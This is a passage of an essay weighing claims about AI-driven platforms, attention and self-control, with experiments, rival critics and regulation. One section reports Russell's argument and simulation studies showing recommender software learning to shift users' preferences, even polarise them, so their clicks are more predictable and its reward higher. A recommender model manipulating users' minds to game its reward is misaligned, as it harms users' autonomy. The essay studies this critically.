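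The two forces reinforce each other, because an extra half hour today makes tomorrow's temptation stronger. When Allcott and colleagues put both into an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Chamorro-Premuzic made a similar guess, telling The People Space that about 10% of people are really good at regulating themselves and 15 to 20% are awful at it.

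This is much better evidence of compulsion than a count of phone checks. But it doesn't fit his claim that people become "a slave" to their habits, since paying people $2.50 an hour cut use by more than a third. People would also have chosen most of the estimated use anyway. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

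The experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from AI, because it treated web browsers and social feeds alike and did not change how any app ranked its posts. Its participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. But weighting the results to resemble the American population raised the estimate, and short video has grown a great deal since 2020. The people who were paid to cut down also reported better concentration and less distraction, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

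### Measuring patience

A person can overuse her phone without becoming less patient in general. Psychologists often measure patience by delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. In a common formula, a reward *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, and less patient people have a higher *k*. If someone can have $50 today or $100 in 30 days, she will wait if her *k* is 0.01, because the $100 is worth about $77 to her now. If her *k* is 0.05, the $100 is worth only $40 to her now, so she will take the $50.

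The same formula explains why people set limits for themselves. Suppose the less patient person has to choose between $50 in 60 days and $100 in 90 days. She values the first at $12.50 and the second at about $18, so she plans to wait for the $100. When the 60 days are up, she will prefer the $50 and take it, unless she has already committed to waiting. Someone who blocks an app for tomorrow but not for today is in the same position.

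Chapter 3 is right only if using the platforms raises *k*. A correlation between phone use and *k* wouldn't show this, because impatience may lead people to use their phones more. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues doesn't show it either. Its participants also thought they exercised and saved too little and ate too much unhealthy food, and people had these problems long before feeds existed. A good test would be to pay some participants to use the platforms less, as Allcott and colleagues did, and give all participants a set of money choices before and after. To show that people in general are becoming less patient, Chamorro-Premuzic would also need results for people of the same age in different decades, and the excerpt has none.

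### The comparison with smoking

Chamorro-Premuzic makes more cautious claims about the brain than about behaviour. He told The People Space that a habit typically has to last 10, 15 or 20 years before researchers can see any effect on the brain. He added that people took a long time to discover that smoking causes lung cancer, so an effect may exist even if nobody has found it. The only evidence of an effect he mentioned to Thoman was "a little bit" on the brain's reward circuits.

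The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives little reason to expect harm. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so even a perfect study of new smokers would have missed it. The impatience he describes comes from habit, and Allcott and colleagues changed people's habits in three weeks. If feeds make people impatient, experiments should be able to detect it within months. Smartphones have also existed for most of his 20 years, although short-video feeds are newer.

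Cigarettes are a more useful comparison for compulsion than for harm. Nicotine is a standard example of habit formation combined with poor self-control, and Allcott and colleagues found both in social media use. But smokers turned out to be at least ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, a gap far too wide for other differences between them to explain. Zhao and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.16 for older children, which is small enough that differences in family income, parenting or temperament could account for all of it.

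## How does his critique compare with others, and what would he do?

Chamorro-Premuzic measures the damage from AI platforms mostly in lost working time and bad habits. He follows Simon in treating attention as a finite resource that information uses up. James Williams, who worked at Google before he studied technology ethics at Oxford, thinks the main danger is that people lose control over where their attention goes. In *Distraction by Design*, Williams (2018) compares the flow of information to the video game Tetris, in which blocks fall faster and faster until the player can't stack them.

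### Focus, will and experience

In *The Citizen is the Product* (2018), Williams divides attention into three "lights". The spotlight lets people do what they want at the moment, the starlight lets them pursue their longer-term goals, and the daylight lets them reflect on which goals to have. Suppose a woman wants to learn the piano but spends every evening for a year watching cooking videos with her full attention. Her spotlight works perfectly, and Chamorro-Premuzic's evidence on switch costs doesn't apply to her. Williams would still say she is badly distracted, because she never learns the piano.

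He also thinks the loss is political, because democratic government rests on the will of the people, and a business that weakens the will turns "the citizen" as well as the user into a product. Chamorro-Premuzic worries about polarisation too, but mainly because it reduces empathy and produces workplaces where everyone thinks alike.

Williams's idea is harder to test than a claim about focus, and he says he is offering a way of thinking, not a scientific theory. But researchers can measure part of it. By setting limits on their own apps, participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues revealed a gap between how they planned to spend their time and how they spent it.

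In *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice* (2019), an interview in The Intercept, Shoshana Zuboff objects that companies secretly collect people's experience as raw material, turn it into predictions and sell those. She adds that companies get their best predictions by shaping what people do, which is close to Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that platforms gain by narrowing behaviour.

They disagree about what is wrong with this trade. Zuboff thinks it hardly matters whether the predictions are accurate, since the companies had no right to the experience. When the interviewer asked whether online advertising could ever be acceptable, she compared the question to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory. Chamorro-Premuzic objects mainly to the effects on behaviour. If a platform secretly recorded everything its users did and used the records to make them more patient and curious,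 Zuboff's objection would still apply, but most of the complaints in *I, Human* would not.

### Who is to blame

Chamorro-Premuzic told Thoman that he wrote the book to make people feel "a little bit ashamed, guilty or embarrassed", so that they would change. The journalist Johann Hari wants people to stop blaming themselves, and argues in *Stolen Focus* that powerful forces took their attention. He says advice about self-control is like pouring itching powder over people and then suggesting they learn to meditate so that they scratch less. He locks his own phone in a small safe to get four undisturbed hours a day, but he thinks such measures have a limited effect. He wants an "attention movement" that would force social media companies to change their business model, much as campaigners got lead out of paint and petrol.

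This remedy doesn't entirely fit Hari's diagnosis. He lists 12 causes of poor attention, including stress and diet, and says technology isn't the biggest, so a new business model would leave the larger causes in place. The comparison with lead also has a weakness, because people want the videos, whereas drivers never wanted lead for its own sake. Some of his figures are no sounder than Chamorro-Premuzic's. He too says people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, though he credits the psychologist Michael Posner rather than Mark.

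Chamorro-Premuzic also gives technology only part of the blame for the rise in anxiety, depression, loneliness and burnout. He told The People Space that it aggravates "maybe 20 or 30%" of that rise, but didn't say where he got the figure.

### Does software learn to make people predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the argument closest to Chamorro-Premuzic's. In his book *Human Compatible*, he says that software built to maximise clicks can do better by changing a user's preferences, so that her clicks become easier to predict, than by learning what she likes. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would tend to push users towards extremes. In his BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, he said that the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to increase its own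 reward.

Chamorro-Premuzic's version depends on a company that wants predictable users because it sells predictions. In Russell's version, the software could learn by trial and error to make users more predictable, even if no company wanted this and its designers believed they were just matching people with videos.

The strategy works only if the software takes later clicks into account. Suppose a woman clicks on half of the comedy clips she sees and 40% of the political ones, but seeing ten political clips would make her partisan enough to click on 80% of them from then on. Over 100 clips, comedy would get 50 clicks. Politics would get 76, with 4 from the first ten clips and 72 from the other 90. Software that maximises only the next click will always choose comedy. Software trained by reinforcement learning, a method that can reward it for total clicks over time, may learn to show her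 politics instead.

Simulations show that this can happen. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a standard learning algorithm consistently polarised simulated users early on so that its later recommendations would succeed more often. Russell co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which simulated a recommender that looked ahead. This recommender drove users' preferences to a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

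But the researchers also wrote the rules for how these simulated users changed their minds. The results show that software will exploit changeable tastes, but they don't show that real people's tastes change this way. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate what these people would choose as a recommender repeatedly learned from their choices. Individual choices became less varied over time with every recommender they tried. This may be weaker evidence for Chamorro-Premuzic's loop than it looks, because the share of choices that people took from the recommender mainly affected how varied their choices were overall, and had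 much less effect on the decline. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the model's assumptions about habit, since 40% of the items that simulated users consider for themselves come from their own past favourites.

Other researchers audit real platforms by running test accounts and recording what the feed shows them. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) began with videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The recommendations almost immediately shifted from the topic towards cheerful, popular videos. By contrast, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes earlier audits in which YouTube's recommendations led towards extreme content and TikTok's towards the political right. The drift towards cheerful videos counts against Russell's claim about extremes, but not necessarily against his claim about predictability,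 since people who will watch any pleasant clip may be very easy to predict. Audits can't settle this because test accounts have no tastes to change.

An experiment with real users comes closer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They also began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. So the order of posts alone can change what people think and whom they follow. But the users did not become significantly more hostile to the other party, and the experiment did not test whether they became easier to predict. An earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms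 found no political effects.

### Earlier alarms

Sceptics doubt that there is an attention crisis. Marion Thain of King's College London, in *Not all digital distractions are negative*, points out that people worried about cheap sensation novels in the 19th century, and that there are no long-term studies to show that attention spans have shrunk. She and her colleagues surveyed 2,093 British adults in 2021. Half felt that their attention span was shorter than it used to be, and half believed the debunked claim that the average adult can concentrate for only eight seconds. People may feel that their attention is declining partly because they have read that it is.

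Chamorro-Premuzic replies that people were wrong to fear newspapers but right to fear television. This is partly fair, because past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence but don't show that the next alarm is false. Television is a weak example, though, because reading could have declined for other reasons. He also distinguishes what people can do from what they usually do. He told McKinsey that a connected smartphone makes its owner more capable than even clever people of the 1760s, but that most people's everyday use of it shows little creativity or curiosity.

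Thain adds that divided attention may have benefits. Half of the people she surveyed thought that switching often between emails, calls and other tasks could make work more efficient and satisfying. She suggests that "attention snacking" might refresh the mind, but offers no test of this. Two-thirds of the same sample thought that switching between devices and media harms people's ability to complete simple tasks, and she says psychological studies support this view.

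### His remedies

Reviewers liked Chamorro-Premuzic's account of the problem more than his solutions. Publishers Weekly called *I, Human* "astute" but noted that he sometimes strays from AI. A 2025 review in an academic journal highly recommended the book but wanted richer solutions, with case studies and interventions that organisations could use. Each chapter ends with a self-assessment questionnaire for readers, and most of his advice is also addressed to individuals.

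He recommends self-control, more time offline and more meetings in person. He reads on an iPad that he never connects to the internet, and he thinks people who order coffee through an app to save 35 seconds should still say good morning to the barista. He tells people to develop empathy and curiosity, because machines can now supply most answers and the advantage lies in asking good questions. He also suggests guessing what an AI would do in your place and then doing something else. This would make a person harder to predict but not obviously better off, since the choices of someone who avoids every film Netflix recommends still depend on Netflix's recommendations.

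He suggests that employers hold meetings without phones and set days without online meetings or email. He also wants companies to train middle managers and let staff experiment with AI. Some companies are trying more technology instead. *The tech attention crisis has hit the workplace* (Stoller, 2026) describes "mind gyms" at the software company ServiceNow, where an AI tutor guides employees through short exercises meant to strengthen focus. The company reports that 75% of employees return to repeat one of them, a sales exercise. But social media companies also try to maximise return visits, and these don't show that anyone concentrates better.

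His advice to individuals is hard to reconcile with his account of the problem. If platforms profit from weak self-control, the people who most need his advice are least able to follow it, and he admits that self-regulation "might not be effective". He also says nobody can take part in the knowledge economy without a smartphone, so staying offline isn't a real choice for most workers. Even users who try to change their feeds may struggle. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that the most effective way to make TikTok stop showing unwanted content was to mark a video "Not Interested", an option the company buries in the interface.

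Shared rules can help when willpower fails. An employee who ignores messages during dinner may look lazy if her colleagues answer them, but not if the whole office has agreed to stop at six. Chamorro-Premuzic sees some promise in such rules, and mentions French limits on contact after work and Swiss schools where children and parents give up their phones for a week. But he thinks outright bans make the banned thing more tempting. He says companies failed when they tried to ban Facebook and are now failing to ban ChatGPT, because employees have both on their phones.

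He also told Thoman that "research and regulation are needed" to protect consumers. The two positions are compatible if the regulation applies to companies. A worker can get round a ban on Facebook by using her phone, but if the law stopped Facebook from playing videos automatically, she would have nothing to get round and no forbidden pleasure to seek.

### Employees' data

Chamorro-Premuzic criticises platforms for turning behaviour into data, yet he wants employers to do more of it. The software he described to the World Economic Forum would use email or Slack records to act as a virtual coach. It might congratulate an employee for contacting people outside her usual network, or for using motivating words in an email to a promising colleague. He would require the data use to be open, opt-in and beneficial to the employee, and he wants companies to keep "creepy" feedback to a minimum.

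These conditions let him consistently accept data collection that serves the people who supply the data and reject it when it serves advertisers at their expense. But the conditions are harder to meet at work than he suggests. If nine people in a team of ten opt in, the tenth reveals something to her manager by refusing. He also moves quickly from metadata, such as who wrote to whom, to the language of the messages, which is much more intrusive. And if the coach praises everyone for the same motivating words, their emails will grow more alike, which is the effect he dislikes in software that completes people's sentences. When the interviewer said she was surprised by such a positive picture, he admitted to being "a little bit naive".

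### Lawsuits, design rules and age limits

Regulation increasingly targets the companies. Stoller reported in July 2026 that landmark lawsuits against some of the largest social media companies had revived the debate over tech addiction. Such cases rest on Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that platforms are built to produce compulsive use. A plaintiff has to show that the design harmed her, and the $650 billion estimate doesn't help with that. She does not have to show that the company sold predictions about her.

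In *Pay Attention*, Michel and Gandon (2024) want governments to prevent companies from capturing attention, not only to deal with results such as false information. They single out features such as endless scrolling and videos that start automatically. They also cite California's legal definition of a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs people's autonomy or choice. An interface can qualify even if the company didn't intend this effect, so a regulator could act without proving the motive that Chamorro-Premuzic attributes to platforms. The definition's idea of autonomy is closer to Williams's than to anything in Chamorro-Premuzic's chapter on distraction.

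The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. This requirement rests on a different claim, that personalised ranking does harm beyond the harm done by the app itself. The experiment on X provides some support for that claim on political opinions, but none on attention or patience.

Age limits, such as Australia's minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, are based on the assumption that young people are especially vulnerable. Chamorro-Premuzic leans toward this view when he praises *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book on childhood and smartphones, and calls its findings "quite shocking". But he also told Thoman that Americans between 60 and 75 spend about eight hours a day on their iPads. If screen time were the problem, an age limit would miss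 some of the heaviest users.

Rules for platforms can also have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a content moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that change, and users then used the platform more, even after the campaign ended. A regulator who checked only the immediate results would have missed these later effects.
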